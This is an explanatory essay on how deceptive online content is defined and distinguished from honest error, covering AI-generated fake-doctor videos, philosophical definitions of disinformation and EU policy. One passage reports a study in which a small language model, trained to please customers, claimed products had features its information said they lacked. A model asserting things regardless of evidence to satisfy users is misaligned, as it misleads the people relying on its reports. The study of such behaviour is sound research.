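# Deceptive Online Content: How It Is Defined, Measured and Told Apart from Honest Error

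## Deceptive content, misinformation and honest error

Deceptive online content is deliberately misleading text, images, audio or video. It includes forged documents, doctored photographs, fake websites and, more recently, videos of people who do not exist. Fact-checkers, platform staff, regulators and researchers try to distinguish it from material that is simply wrong. This is difficult because a lie and a mistake can use exactly the same words. Two examples, 77 years apart, illustrate most of the terms used in this field.

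On the night of 2 November 1948, the Chicago Tribune printed a first edition with the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman". Harry Truman, the sitting president, had beaten Thomas Dewey, the governor of New York. As American Heritage's *Newspaper Headline* recounts, a printers' strike had forced the paper to choose its headlines much earlier than usual, all the polls favored Dewey, and the editors trusted the judgment of a longtime reporter, Arthur Sears Henning. More than 150,000 copies were on the street before the editors reconsidered, according to WBEZ's *The Tribune messes up…or, what ever happened to President Dewey?*. The paper then sent out trucks to collect the edition and replaced it with a more cautious one.

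The modern example is a YouTube video from October 2025. In it, a self-described "Dr. Isabela Navarro", wearing a white coat and displaying diplomas, claims that honey raises testosterone in humans. Some studies have explored this effect in rats, but there is no solid evidence for it in people. Navarro is an AI-generated avatar and the diplomas are fake, but the video had no label disclosing this. The case comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, for which a group of fact-checking organisations examined widely viewed posts on six platforms. The channel posts only AI-generated videos of the same avatar and earns money through YouTube. When the fact-checkers looked, it had 27,800 subscribers and the honey video had 61,700 views.

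### The basic terms

Both the headline and the video are *misleading content*, meaning content likely to give its audience a false belief, whether or not its literal statements are false. The philosopher Fallis (2015) points out in *What Is Disinformation?* that a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it, and treats misleading information the same way, since it must be likely to mislead but need not do so every time.

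Content can also deceive without a false sentence. During the 2004 US presidential campaign, someone circulated a photograph that seemed to show John Kerry sharing a stage with Jane Fonda at a rally against the Vietnam War. It was a composite of two photographs from different events. False statements can be harmless. Fallis's examples include sarcasm and road maps, which show roads far wider than they are because they would be invisible at true scale.

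*Disinformation* is commonly defined as false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, and *misinformation* as such content spread without that intent. Some philosophers, including Fallis, reject the intent condition for disinformation, and legal definitions vary. The Tribune headline is the stock example of misinformation, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Disinformation the Same as Misinformation?* (2022) uses it to explain the word to the public.

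*Honest error* is narrower than misinformation because it covers only mistakes made by someone trying in good faith to get the facts right. Fallis lists negligence and unconscious bias alongside honest mistakes as sources of inaccurate information. A person who forwards a rumour without caring whether it is true has not intentionally deceived anyone, but has hardly made an honest error either.

The Tribune case is closer to that border than the usual account suggests. The paper was staunchly Republican and unfriendly to Truman, and it named a winner before the count was finished. Wishful thinking may have contributed. But in *Walter Trohan Oral History Interview* (Hess, 1972), Trohan, then executive director of the paper's Washington bureau, said that the Tribune had endorsed Dewey only "grudgingly" and that he, "like everybody else", had expected Dewey to win until a few days before the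 vote. The paper also had nothing to gain from naming a false winner, since the returns would expose the mistake within hours. It seems to have made an honest, if hasty, error.

The Navarro video is harder to classify because it invites two false beliefs. The first is that a doctor called Isabela Navarro exists. Whoever made the channel knew she didn't and supplied the diplomas anyway, which is hard to read as anything but an attempt to deceive. The second is the claim about honey. We don't know whether the maker knew it was unsupported, believed it, or didn't care. So the video is disinformation about its speaker, but possibly only misinformation about honey. *Deceptive content* is the wider term for anything whose misleading effect is not accidental, because someone intends it or, on some accounts, because someone systematically gains from it.

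Researchers often use these terms more loosely than these definitions. Many studies call all false content "misinformation", regardless of intent. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) applies the word to false claims about science "whether accidental or deliberate". Science Feedback writes "mis/disinformation", arguing that nobody can formally establish intent from an isolated post. From here on, "misinformation" means only the unintentional kind, and "mis/disinformation" covers false or misleading content for which a study did not or could not establish intent. Studies that use "misinformation" in the broader sense are identified as such.

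*Malinformation*, a term from Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan in First Draft's *Council of Europe Report*, is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public. *Satire* is knowingly false but is not meant to mislead anyone, though a few credulous readers may still believe it. For example, the Onion reported that Al Gore had put his infant son in a rocket to escape a dying planet.

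*AI-generated content* is text, images, audio or video made wholly or partly by a generative AI system, whether or not it is deceptive. A *deepfake* is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event. The clearest cases depict someone who exists. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes TikTok videos that impersonate practising doctors, including the orthopaedic surgeon Brad Weening, whose likeness is used to claim that turmeric lowers blood sugar. Navarro also fits the definition if "a real person" means someone viewers believe is real, but stricter definitions require a person who exists.

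### Five questions that people run together

When people call a post "fake", they may mean that it is false, that its author is dishonest, or that a machine made it. Often they also mean that it is popular and doing harm. Each of these is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

| Question | "Dewey Defeats Truman" | The Navarro video |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mislead? | Yes. The named winner had lost. | Yes, about the doctor and about honey. |
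| Did anyone mean it to? | No sign of it. | About the doctor, almost certainly. About honey, unknown. |
| Did AI make it? | No. | Yes. |
| Who saw it? | Over 150,000 copies reached the street. Nobody knows how many people read one. | 61,700 views. |
| What did it change? | Probably what many Chicagoans believed for a few hours. | Unknown. |

Whether a person or AI made the content doesn't determine whether it was meant to deceive, and each answer in the two columns can change without changing the others. A licensed physician who had misread a rat study could film the same claim about honey in good faith, and the video would be just as misleading without AI or deceit. If the Tribune's editors had known that Truman was ahead, the same three-word headline would have been a lie. The Kerry photograph was a deliberate deception made years before generative models could have produced it.

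An AI label identifies how content was made, but not whether it is true, and most AI-made mis/disinformation has no label. Maldita.es' *YouTube’s fake doctors* (2026), an investigation by a Spanish fact-checking organisation, describes a channel whose "Dr Castillo" says that seven fruits, including kiwi and purple grapes, prevent and kill cancer cells. YouTube labels that video as AI-made, but a viewer cannot learn from the label whether the claim about fruit is true. Much of the AI-generated material on social media also shows humorous or absurd scenes, which need not give anyone a false belief.

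Whether a post misleads can depend on how much of it a person sees. Maldita.es examined a "Dr Richard Ben" video about daily habits to prevent cancer after the age of 50. Its thumbnail, the still image that advertises it, contains the claim that cancer will disappear within 24 hours. The video drew more than 430,000 views in under three months, and an unknown number of other people saw only the thumbnail as they scrolled past.

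Treating evidence about one question as evidence about another does the most harm with audience figures, because the numbers are so large. Maldita.es found 1,046 YouTube channels using AI to spread false health advice, with almost 1.84 billion views between them. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), also by Maldita.es, counted 232 similar Facebook accounts with more than 81.5 million followers in total. These totals are good evidence that the material is not obscure. They are weaker evidence about the people in the audience, since one person can follow a dozen such accounts and some viewers may watch only to laugh at the content. They are not evidence of what anyone came to believe or whether anyone stopped taking their diabetes medication.

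### From maker to reader

Asking whether anyone meant a post to mislead also means asking whose intent is at issue, because several people can be involved in making and spreading it. Wardle and Derakhshan split the process into creation, reproduction and distribution, and Derakhshan also lists three elements: an agent, a message and an interpreter. A slightly longer chain is useful in practice, running from maker to first poster to resharer to platform to reader.

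The *maker* produces the item. Makers act from financial, political, social or psychological motives, according to First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder*. Money seems the obvious motive for the fake doctors. One Spanish-language channel with 1.6 million subscribers sells memberships at €1.99 to €24.99 a month, and a French-language one links to a health guide for about €8. The motive is not always visible, though. Most of the 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found sold nothing openly, and its suggestion that they were building an audience to make money from later is an inference. A maker may also be several people who disagree. Trohan had lost confidence in Dewey by election day because he could not find anybody in Chicago who planned to vote for him, yet his own paper announced a Dewey victory.

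The *first poster* makes the item public but may not have created it. The investigative outlet Indicator has reported that operators of fake-doctor accounts often copy each other's scripts or entire videos. Someone who does this knows roughly where the material came from but may know nothing about how its claims arose.

A *resharer* is much more likely to be acting in good faith. Indicator reported that a relative of Taylor Coffman, an actor who writes about health, sent her an Instagram video by a "Dr. John Valentine". It advised viewers to soak their feet in hydrogen peroxide before bed to reset their immune system by morning. Valentine is an AI avatar with more than 1.3 million followers. When Coffman objected, the relative replied that "this is a doctor and you're not". Neither of them was lying. The deception began before the video reached the relative, who was deceived by it and then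 spread it.

People also reshare false claims to expose them. A photograph in the Truman Library shows Truman in St. Louis two days after the 1948 election, holding up the Tribune with its headline "Dewey Defeats Truman." The photograph made the headline famous but didn't mislead viewers, who already knew that Truman had won.

The *platform* stores the item, shows it to people and sometimes shares advertising money with the account behind it. A company hosting millions of videos will usually have no view about a particular one until somebody complains. After that, it can no longer say it did not know, even though the video itself has not changed. Kim (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health videos on YouTube?"), reports an example from South Korea. Of the 100 most-viewed videos on elderly health posted to YouTube in April 2026, 42 used AI, and 24 of those featured fake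 doctors or other fake experts; real experts appeared in six. When a member of parliament raised the matter, Google Korea reviewed 100 videos, removed ten channels and the 31 videos on them, added missing AI labels to 13 videos and stopped ten from earning money.

The last element is the *reader* (or viewer), whose knowledge the maker cannot control. Coffman recognised the hydrogen peroxide video as nonsense, but her relative found the same footage credible because it showed a doctor. Whether content is likely to mislead therefore depends partly on who is likely to see it.

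### Why it matters which one it is

Someone who has made an honest error wants to be right, so evidence is usually enough to prompt a correction. The Tribune's editors needed only the returns. The operator of the Navarro channel would be unlikely to take the video down on learning that the honey studies were done in rats. When someone gains from a falsehood, the response has to change the incentive, which can mean closing accounts, cutting off revenue or going to court. Maldita.es notes that posing as a doctor in Spain can lead to a criminal charge. The right response also depends on the kind of gain. First Draft objects to lumping together people who want profit and people who want political gain, and the distinction matters here because losing advertising money would hardly trouble a government propagandist.

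Fallis observes that the signs that someone is lying probably differ from the signs that someone does not know what they are talking about. A search for factual mistakes will find both kinds of speaker without distinguishing between them.

Penalties meant for deceivers do harm when they are applied to people who didn't intend to deceive. A rule that treated every account sharing the Valentine video as a source of disinformation would penalize Coffman's relative, and might well penalize Coffman if she posted it with a rebuttal. The accusation alone can destroy a doctor's or reporter's reputation, and people can abuse it. Wardle and Derakhshan avoided the phrase "fake news" partly because politicians had begun to apply it to coverage they disliked, which made it a tool for restricting the press.

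Advice to replace diabetes medication with turmeric is equally dangerous to a patient whether it comes from a fraudster or a well-meaning relative. That is a good reason to correct a false claim as soon as someone has shown it to be false, without waiting to find out why it was made. Calling its author a liar requires further evidence that the author meant to deceive.

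## What makes content deceptive

Calling someone a liar requires evidence of intent, but it is less clear whether calling a headline or a video deceptive does. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1990s, usually by proposing a definition of disinformation and then looking for counterexamples, either something the definition covers that plainly isn't disinformation or something it leaves out that plainly is.

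Fallis applied this test to the main proposals, assuming that disinformation represents the world as being a certain way, that it is likely to create false beliefs, and that this is no accident. Most of the disagreement is about what "no accident" means.

### Repairing the definition

The philosopher Luciano Floridi suggested in 1996 that disinformation arises whenever the process of information is defective. That would include the Chicago Tribune's mistaken headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", even though the editors did not intend to deceive anyone. Floridi's 2005 version added that the source must know the content is false, which excludes the headline because the editors believed it. This definition is still too broad, because it includes jokes and Onion articles, whose sources also know they are false.

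James Fetzer, also a philosopher, had avoided this problem in 2004 by modelling disinformation on lying. He defined it as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. This definition excludes jokes, but it is too broad because it includes statements that happen to be true. Suppose the police ask where your friend is. You think he is with his cousins outside the city, so you say he is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck he really is. You have lied, but what you told the police is true. Fetzer's definition is also too narrow, because it covers only statements. It excludes the composite photograph of John Kerry and Jane Fonda, and the maps that the Soviet Union falsified during the Cold War to hide important sites.

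Floridi's 2011 definition handles both problems by defining disinformation as false content, in words or pictures, that the source conveys in order to mislead. The definition still includes lies that nobody would fall for, such as a child's comment on Paul Krugman's blog that Krugman has cooties. A larger difficulty is that it requires the content to be false.

Content can mislead even when every sentence in it passes a fact-check. When pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he truthfully replied, "Not far away," and they failed to realise who he was. A television commercial compared Black Flag Roach Killer with a leading competitor without showing anything false, but the advertisers had used roaches bred to resist the competitor's type of poison. In both cases the audience drew a false conclusion that nobody had stated. Philosophers call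 a conclusion that is conveyed but not stated an *implicature*. Fallis thinks that misleading people through false implicatures may be more common than outright falsehood. It carries less stigma than lying and is harder to prove, so deceivers have good reason to use true statements when they can.

In an earlier definition, from 2009, Fallis had dropped the requirement that the information be false. The definition covered misleading information that the source intends, or at least foresees, will be misleading. He included foresight to cover cases like a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise. Its makers wanted to teach people to spot inaccurate information online. They didn't want anyone to believe the page, but could foresee that some people might. But the Onion's editors can also foresee that some people might believe their satire. Iran's state news agency once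 reported, as fact, an Onion poll in which 77% of rural white voters preferred the company of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad to that of Barack Obama. So Fallis removed foresight and kept only the intention that the content *be misleading*. This still covers the Minnesota page, which had to be convincing to work as a lesson, but not Onion stories, which work even when readers recognize them as satire.

Sincere conspiracy theorists are harder to fit into a definition of deceptive content. Many people who say that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks believe it, so they neither intend nor expect to mislead anyone. Yet some websites attract more readers by promoting such claims, because readers find them convincing, and this rewards the sites for continuing. Fallis compares this to false alarm calls among animals. In many species, 10 to 15 percent of alarm calls come when there is no imminent threat.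 Other animals run away, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. A squirrel can benefit from such calls even though it presumably has no intentions about what other squirrels believe.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2010) defined deception in a way that can apply to animals such as squirrels. On his definition, a sender deceives by systematically sending misleading signals that benefit the sender at the receiver's expense. This excludes lies that don't harm the receiver, as when someone falsely tells a friend "You look great!" Dropping the requirement of harm would include these lies, but the definition would still require the sender to benefit. Patients who lie to their doctors about diet, exercise or medication to avoid embarrassment intend to mislead, but they may get the wrong treatment and end up worse off.

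Defining disinformation by intent to mislead excludes sincere believers who profit from misleading people, while defining it by benefit to the source excludes liars who lose by it. Fallis's final definition, misleading information that has the *function* of misleading, covers both cases. Things can acquire a function by design, as a chair does, or through a history of useful effects, as a heart does. A forged document has the function of misleading by design. A conspiracy site run by believers can acquire that function because misleading people keeps the site going.

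The table applies six of the definitions to seven of Fallis's test cases. "Yes" means the case is disinformation under that definition. The last column also gives the answers Fallis thinks are correct.

| Test case | Source knows it is false (Floridi, 2005) | A lie (Fetzer) | False and meant to mislead (Floridi, 2011) | Intended to be misleading | Benefits sender at receiver's expense (Skyrms) | Function of misleading |
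|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Satire | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Accidental truth | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Doctored photograph | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True but misleading statement | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere conspiracy theory that pays | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patient's lie to a doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

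Floridi replied that these cases were interesting but too fine-grained to matter, like measuring the railway between two cities in centimetres. Fallis answered that they are common and can be dangerous. He is surely right about true but misleading content, since the roach commercial was ordinary advertising. He concedes that there may be no perfect definition, and that design and benefit may be separate ways for content to be deceptive that the term "function" merely groups together.

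All six definitions exclude the Tribune's headline, but a one-off mistake with nothing to gain is an easy case. A harder case is a health blogger who reads studies carefully, gets one wrong, and for years earns a living from readers whom the mistake persuades. The blogger has made an honest error but, on Fallis's definition, may also be publishing disinformation. Fallis's answer would depend on whether the income comes from readers being misled. He notes that The Onion also profits from false stories, but does so because readers find them amusing.

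A post's function depends on its history, so one of two identical posts can be disinformation while the other is not, just as a perfect copy of *The Starry Night* is not a Van Gogh. A post can also become disinformation later, as an Onion story would if its editors seriously defended it in the mainstream press. Fallis thinks silence can have the same effect when a source sees that people are misled and passes up a chance to correct them. If the Tribune's editors had learned the result and left the first edition on the street, their honest error would have begun to turn into disinformation.

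### Ignorance without a deceiver

Some campaigns can work without making anyone believe something false. El Mawas, in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content* (2025), cites scientists backed by the tobacco industry who spread doubt about the link between tobacco and cancer. A smoker who concluded only that the question was unsettled had not acquired a false belief, but had failed to learn that the link was real. Fallis considered expanding his definition to include preventing true beliefs for this sort of reason.

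*Knowledge and Disinformation* (Simion, 2023) counts content as disinformation in a particular context if, in normal conditions, it is disposed to create or increase ignorance there. Ignorance includes having a false belief, losing knowledge, missing the chance to gain it, or ending up further from it than before. Normal conditions are roughly those in which the human capacities for gaining knowledge acquired that function. The content need not be false, and nobody has to intend anything or benefit.

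Simion supports the definition with two imagined cases. In one, a trusted journalist on a village television station is far too impressed by any scientific disagreement, and reports that scientists disagree about climate change and the safety of vaccines. The report is true, because a few do. Villagers then hesitate to believe experts who say that vaccines are safe. Simion considers this a classic case of disinformation and thinks any definition that excludes it needs replacing.

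The other case is a "black-box" AI system, meaning that its designers can't follow its inner workings. It learns to spread false claims about Covid vaccines systematically, although its designers never intended this and neither the system nor any user benefits. Simion argues that the system doesn't have the function of misleading in either of the ways Fallis describes, but that we should still call its output disinformation.

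She also gives a version for a particular audience, which uses probabilities. A message *r* carries disinformation about a claim *p* if *p* is true and

P(*p* | *r*) < P(*p*)

where P is the probability that the audience's available evidence gives to *p*. Say a villager's evidence makes it 95% likely that vaccines are safe, and only 80% likely once the broadcast is added. Vaccines are safe, so the broadcast was disinformation for that villager, even though it contained only true sentences and the villager's evidence still favours the truth. These are probabilities that the evidence supports, which may differ from how confident the villager feels. Someone who already distrusts vaccines can still be a victim, because the broadcast weakens the good evidence within their reach.

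*On Conceptual Disinformation* (Simion and Kelp, 2026) restates the argument that disinformation requires neither intention nor function, and adds the case of convinced conspiracy theorists. It also describes "conceptual disinformation", which increases people's ignorance of concepts and so "detaches us from meanings". Persuading people that a scientific "theory" is just a guess seems to be an example.

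A defender of Fallis could reply that learning systems like the imagined AI don't usually acquire systematic habits for no reason. If training rewarded attention, and vaccine falsehoods got attention because people believed them, then the falsehoods persisted because they misled people, much as the squirrel's calls do. If nothing of the kind happened, the output looks more like a malfunction. The two sides disagree about whether a malfunction can be disinformation, so this case alone can't show which side is right.

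A more serious worry, which Simion raises herself, is that her definition covers too much. Suppose I tell you that it is raining, and you know that Mary dislikes rain. My remark lowers the probability that Mary is out for a walk. If she is walking anyway, the definition makes my remark disinformation about Mary. Simion replies that requiring intent would excuse people who sincerely spread doubt about climate science, and that people can disinform blamelessly, just as they can do other bad things blamelessly. She adds that accusing me would sound wrong only because nobody was discussing Mary. She thereby explains why the accusation sounds odd but concedes that it is strictly true. That doesn't much help someone counting disinformation in a sample of posts, because a great many true sentences lower the probability of some other truth.

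Ausili (2025) argues in *The inseparable link between disinformation and attitudes* that the definition is too broad because it leaves out the intentions of the people who create and spread the content. The dispute depends mainly on whether someone who sincerely spreads doubt is disinforming. Anyone who thinks so cannot require intent and needs some other way to limit the definition. Fallis's benefit condition is one, but under it the village journalist would not be disinforming unless the station gained from the villagers' confusion.

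Under Simion's definition, the Tribune's headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" was clearly disinformation. Truman had won. Suppose a Chicagoan's evidence that night gave Truman a one-in-five chance of having won, and the headline lowered it to one in fifty. Conditions were also normal, since people ordinarily believe a newspaper's report of an election. The editors were therefore, at most, blameless disinformers. Simion can still distinguish honest error, but only by judging blame separately. The journalist in her own example might be judged blameworthy, because she describes the journalist's respect for fringe dissent as unjustified.

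El Mawas thinks the confusion arises because "disinformation" names both a kind of content and a kind of act, and only the act can have an intention behind it. On this proposal, misinformation *as content* is anything with a high capacity, in its context, to lead its audience away from truth or towards falsehood. Sharing it without meaning to mislead is misinformation *as an activity*, and sharing it in order to mislead is disinformation as an activity. The village journalist misinforms people with true content that has false implications. The AI system's output is a problem of content, which others can tackle without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead.

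This again treats honest error as something people do. It also eases a conflict El Mawas describes between the need for care before accusing someone of deceit and the urgency of dealing with what they have posted. But much of the gain comes from renaming, since what Simion calls disinformation is close to what El Mawas calls misinformation as content. The terms are also somewhat confusing, because El Mawas allows "disinformation" as a label for outright false content, which would make the Tribune's headline disinformation that its editors spread by misinforming.

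Abath (2025), in *What's Going On?*, accepts Simion's account for the sake of argument and adds that disinformation often exploits an existing lack of *understanding*, which is a grasp of how facts fit together. Abath borrows Richard, a character from a 2016 experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues on when people credit others with understanding. Richard knows many facts about Mercury's odd orbit and about general relativity but has never learned that one explains the other. In Abath's version, a slick website tells Richard that a hidden "dark twin" of Mercury is responsible, and he can't see that the twin is unnecessary because he doesn't know that relativity already explains the orbit. A reviewer pointed out to Abath that someone who had never heard of the odd orbit might not care about the website's explanation, so knowing a little can make a person easier to deceive than knowing nothing.

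People who lack understanding can usually defer to experts, but Abath warns that this fails when fake experts copy the outward signs of real ones. Taylor Coffman's relative, for example, trusted "Dr. John Valentine" because he was a doctor. Abath's cases are thought experiments and don't measure how much protection understanding gives. But they matter for every definition based on whether content is likely to mislead, because that depends on what the audience already understands. Abath notes that his argument would work equally well with a definition based on intent or function.

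Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) propose combining Fallis's misleading function with Simion's focus on ignorance. Requiring a function would help separate deception from error, but it would also exclude the AI case as Simion describes it, unless "function" is defined much more loosely.

### Speech that is indifferent to truth

Someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true falls between a liar and a person who makes an honest mistake. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for this kind of speech in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. A bullshitter also has a motive, but it is "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

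Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The politician doesn't know or care whether this is true or whether anyone believes it, as long as he seems sincere. Seeming sincere matters to Frankfurt because he thought that bullshitters do deceive people about one thing, which is what they are up to. He also held that nobody can lie and bullshit at the same time. Fisher notes that later philosophers have found apparent counterexamples to every part of this account.

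The Navarro video's claim about honey may well belong here. If its maker picked a topic that draws viewers and never asked whether the claim was true, the maker did not intend to deceive anyone about honey. The maker would then be using the white coat and diplomas to pretend that someone had checked the claim, which is the kind of pretence Frankfurt emphasised.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter because it predicts likely words without regard for their truth. According to Fisher, they distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which isn't. A system with no mind could produce only the soft kind.

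Fisher doubts that even soft bullshit applies so easily, because indifference may itself be a state of mind. Even if it only means lacking an attitude, it is unclear whether a language model says anything at all. Stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" have not greeted anyone. Fisher therefore drops the requirement of "saying" and proposes that a model bullshits when it answers a request for facts with a factual claim it has not first assessed for truth. By this standard, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. When asked again in November, it replied that there was no record of such an incident.

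*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process that rewards assertions for sounding convincing, whatever their accuracy, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". Like Fallis's idea of a function, this account locates the fault in how the content came about. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the Glasgow argument because its implications are implausible and its broader aims incoherent. Routledge also argues, in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, that Frankfurt's project was moral. Researchers can try to measure bullshit if the word only describes how text is made, but if it is an accusation, there must be someone to accuse.

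Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did so with a "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement being true, measured with multiple-choice questions, and whether the model asserts that statement when answering a user. If its assertions follow those probabilities, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0, even when the model is wrong, which is the counterpart of an honest mistake. A systematic liar would assert what it rates as improbable, so *r* would be close to −1 and the index would again be close to 0. The index approaches 1 when the assertions are nearly unrelated to the probabilities.

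In one experiment, researchers used a small language model, Llama-3-8b, as a shopping assistant to report whether a product had a feature the customer wanted. They compared the model before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
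| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually said yes regardless of the information it had. Liang and colleagues found that it had stopped reporting the facts more than it had become confused about them. This behavior closely resembles that of Frankfurt's salesman-like speaker, but the result comes from an old, small model rewarded for pleasing customers, so it is weak evidence of how often current systems do the same. The experiment also can't justify calling the multiple-choice probabilities "beliefs", which is a choice of terminology.

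Most deceptive content made with AI can be classified as deceptive without deciding whether the machine has a mind. Fallis considers a press secretary who innocently passes on her boss's disinformation, which is still disinformation because the boss intends to mislead people. A language model that writes a fake doctor's script can be in the same position as the press secretary, regardless of what, if anything, it believes. Whether the machine has a mind becomes a question only when no person intended the falsehood.

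### What an investigator would have to prove

The choice of definition changes how much work an investigation involves. The honey claim in the Navarro video shows how.

| Definition | What to prove | The honey claim |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | The maker believed the claim was false and meant to mislead. | No evidence of what the maker believed. |
| False and meant to mislead | The claim is false, and the source meant to mislead. | A lack of solid evidence in people falls short of proof that honey has no effect. |
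| Intended to be misleading | The claim is likely to mislead, and the source intended that. | Likely to mislead. The fake diplomas show intent about the doctor, but not clearly about honey. |
| Benefits sender at receiver's expense | Misleading people systematically pays the source and costs the audience. | The channel earns money. What viewers lost is unknown. |
| Function of misleading | The claim is likely to mislead, and the source either intends this or systematically gains from it. | Needs a link between the income and viewers' false beliefs. |
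| Disposed to create ignorance | In this context, the claim tends to leave viewers further from knowledge. | Probably satisfied, without any evidence about the maker. |
| Indifferent to truth | The maker did not care whether the claim was true and hid that. | Unknown. Evidence of whether anyone checked the script would help. |

Under El Mawas's approach, an investigator could determine what the content is likely to do and either judge the maker's intention separately or leave it undecided.

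Evidence of gain is often easier to find than evidence of intent, and the European Union's definition mentions economic or political gain as well as deception. But income alone doesn't meet Fallis's criterion, because a viewer who watches Navarro for a laugh can earn the channel as much advertising money as one who believes her. Sales of something that only a believer would buy, such as a honey supplement for raising testosterone, would be much better evidence that the deception itself makes money.

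Calling content "likely to mislead" also requires specifying an audience and how much of it must be misled. Fallis suggests borrowing the "reasonable person" standard that the US Federal Trade Commission applies to deceptive advertising. He also reports that American courts hearing false-advertising cases under the Lanham Act usually find an advertisement deceptive if it conveys a false claim to at least 15% of its target audience. That threshold is fairly low, since a post could meet it even if five out of six people in its target audience were not misled.

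Under Simion's definition, an investigator does not need to know what the maker believed or intended, but does need to know a lot about the audience. She argues that fact-checking alone will miss most disinformation, and that detection must consider the evidence people already have. In the village example, checking the journalist's sentences would find no errors. An investigator would have to find out what the villagers already knew about vaccines and what they took a report of scientific disagreement to mean.

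## Working definitions in law and research

Prosecutors, auditors and fact-checkers have to decide disputed cases that philosophers can leave open, and their institutions use quite different tests. An invented post will help to compare these tests. A woman in Leeds runs a public page about health and posts that dandelion tea cures type 2 diabetes. She wrote the text herself and sincerely believes it. Above it she puts a realistic AI-made picture of a smiling patient beside a normal blood-sugar reading, and she thinks of the picture as decoration. The page has readers across Europe and earns her some advertising money every month.

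### The EU definition, clause by clause

The most influential European definition is in the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). Under this agreement, online platforms, advertising bodies, fact-checkers and campaign groups commit to measures such as keeping advertisements away from disinformation. The wording has changed since the first version, the *Code of Practice* of 2018, but people still quote the older text.

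| Clause | 2018 wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "verifiably false or misleading information" | "false or misleading content" |
| Purpose | "for economic gain or to intentionally deceive the public" | "an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain" |
| Harm | "may cause public harm" | "may cause public harm" |

Content has to satisfy all three clauses. In the content clause, "misleading" covers true statements that give a false impression and claims that overstate the evidence, like the one about honey and testosterone. The current text drops "verifiably", which meant that somebody had to be able to check the content, and doesn't replace it with another standard of proof.

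The word "or" in the purpose clause means that pursuing profit is enough to satisfy it. Someone who invents cures to attract advertising money is covered even if nobody can show an intention to deceive, and so is a good deal of commercial bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. The clause still concerns purpose, so a person who would have posted anyway and happens to earn money arguably doesn't satisfy it.

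Unlike Fallis's definition, the clause doesn't require the gain to come from misleading people. Read literally, it would cover many honest mistakes in commercial newspapers, such as the Chicago Tribune's false headline about Dewey. But a footnote excludes reporting errors, along with satire, parody, misleading advertising and "clearly identified partisan news and commentary".

Interpretations of the purpose clause differ. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory, summarises the dominant EU definitions as requiring that someone spread the content both intentionally and for possible economic or political gain. On that summary, gain is required in addition to intent and can't replace it.

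The harm clause is easier to satisfy, since "may" means that nobody has to show that anyone was hurt. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, the 2018 Code described public harm as threats to democratic politics and policymaking and to public goods, including the protection of citizens' health. False medical advice therefore qualifies easily. Neither version specifies how likely or how serious the harm must be.

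The current Code also uses "Disinformation", with a capital D, in a much wider sense that includes influence operations, foreign interference and misinformation. The signatories define misinformation as false or misleading content shared "without harmful intent", for example by people who pass it to friends and family in good faith. This definition overlaps slightly with that of disinformation in the narrow sense, because a well-meant lie is spread with intent to deceive but without harmful intent. The European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice* explained that the main target would remain disinformation in the narrow sense, but readers of the Code still have to check which sense applies.

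### What the Code requires of platforms

The Code began as industry self-regulation. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, with effect from 1 July 2025. The Code doesn't make disinformation illegal or place any duty on the woman in Leeds.

Article 35 of the DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to reduce certain risks that their services pose to society. According to the European Commission, the Code is now a benchmark for judging whether they have done so, and independent auditors check every year whether signatories have kept their commitments. Full adherence may count as an appropriate way of reducing risk, but refusing to sign does not in itself break the law.

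The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* lets each signatory decide which commitments to accept. Signatories can later withdraw from a commitment they consider no longer relevant or practicable, if they explain why. The strengthened 2022 version contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. In February 2025 it had 42 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok but not X. Science Feedback notes that several platforms retreated from earlier voluntary commitments in early 2025, just as the Code was gaining legal weight.

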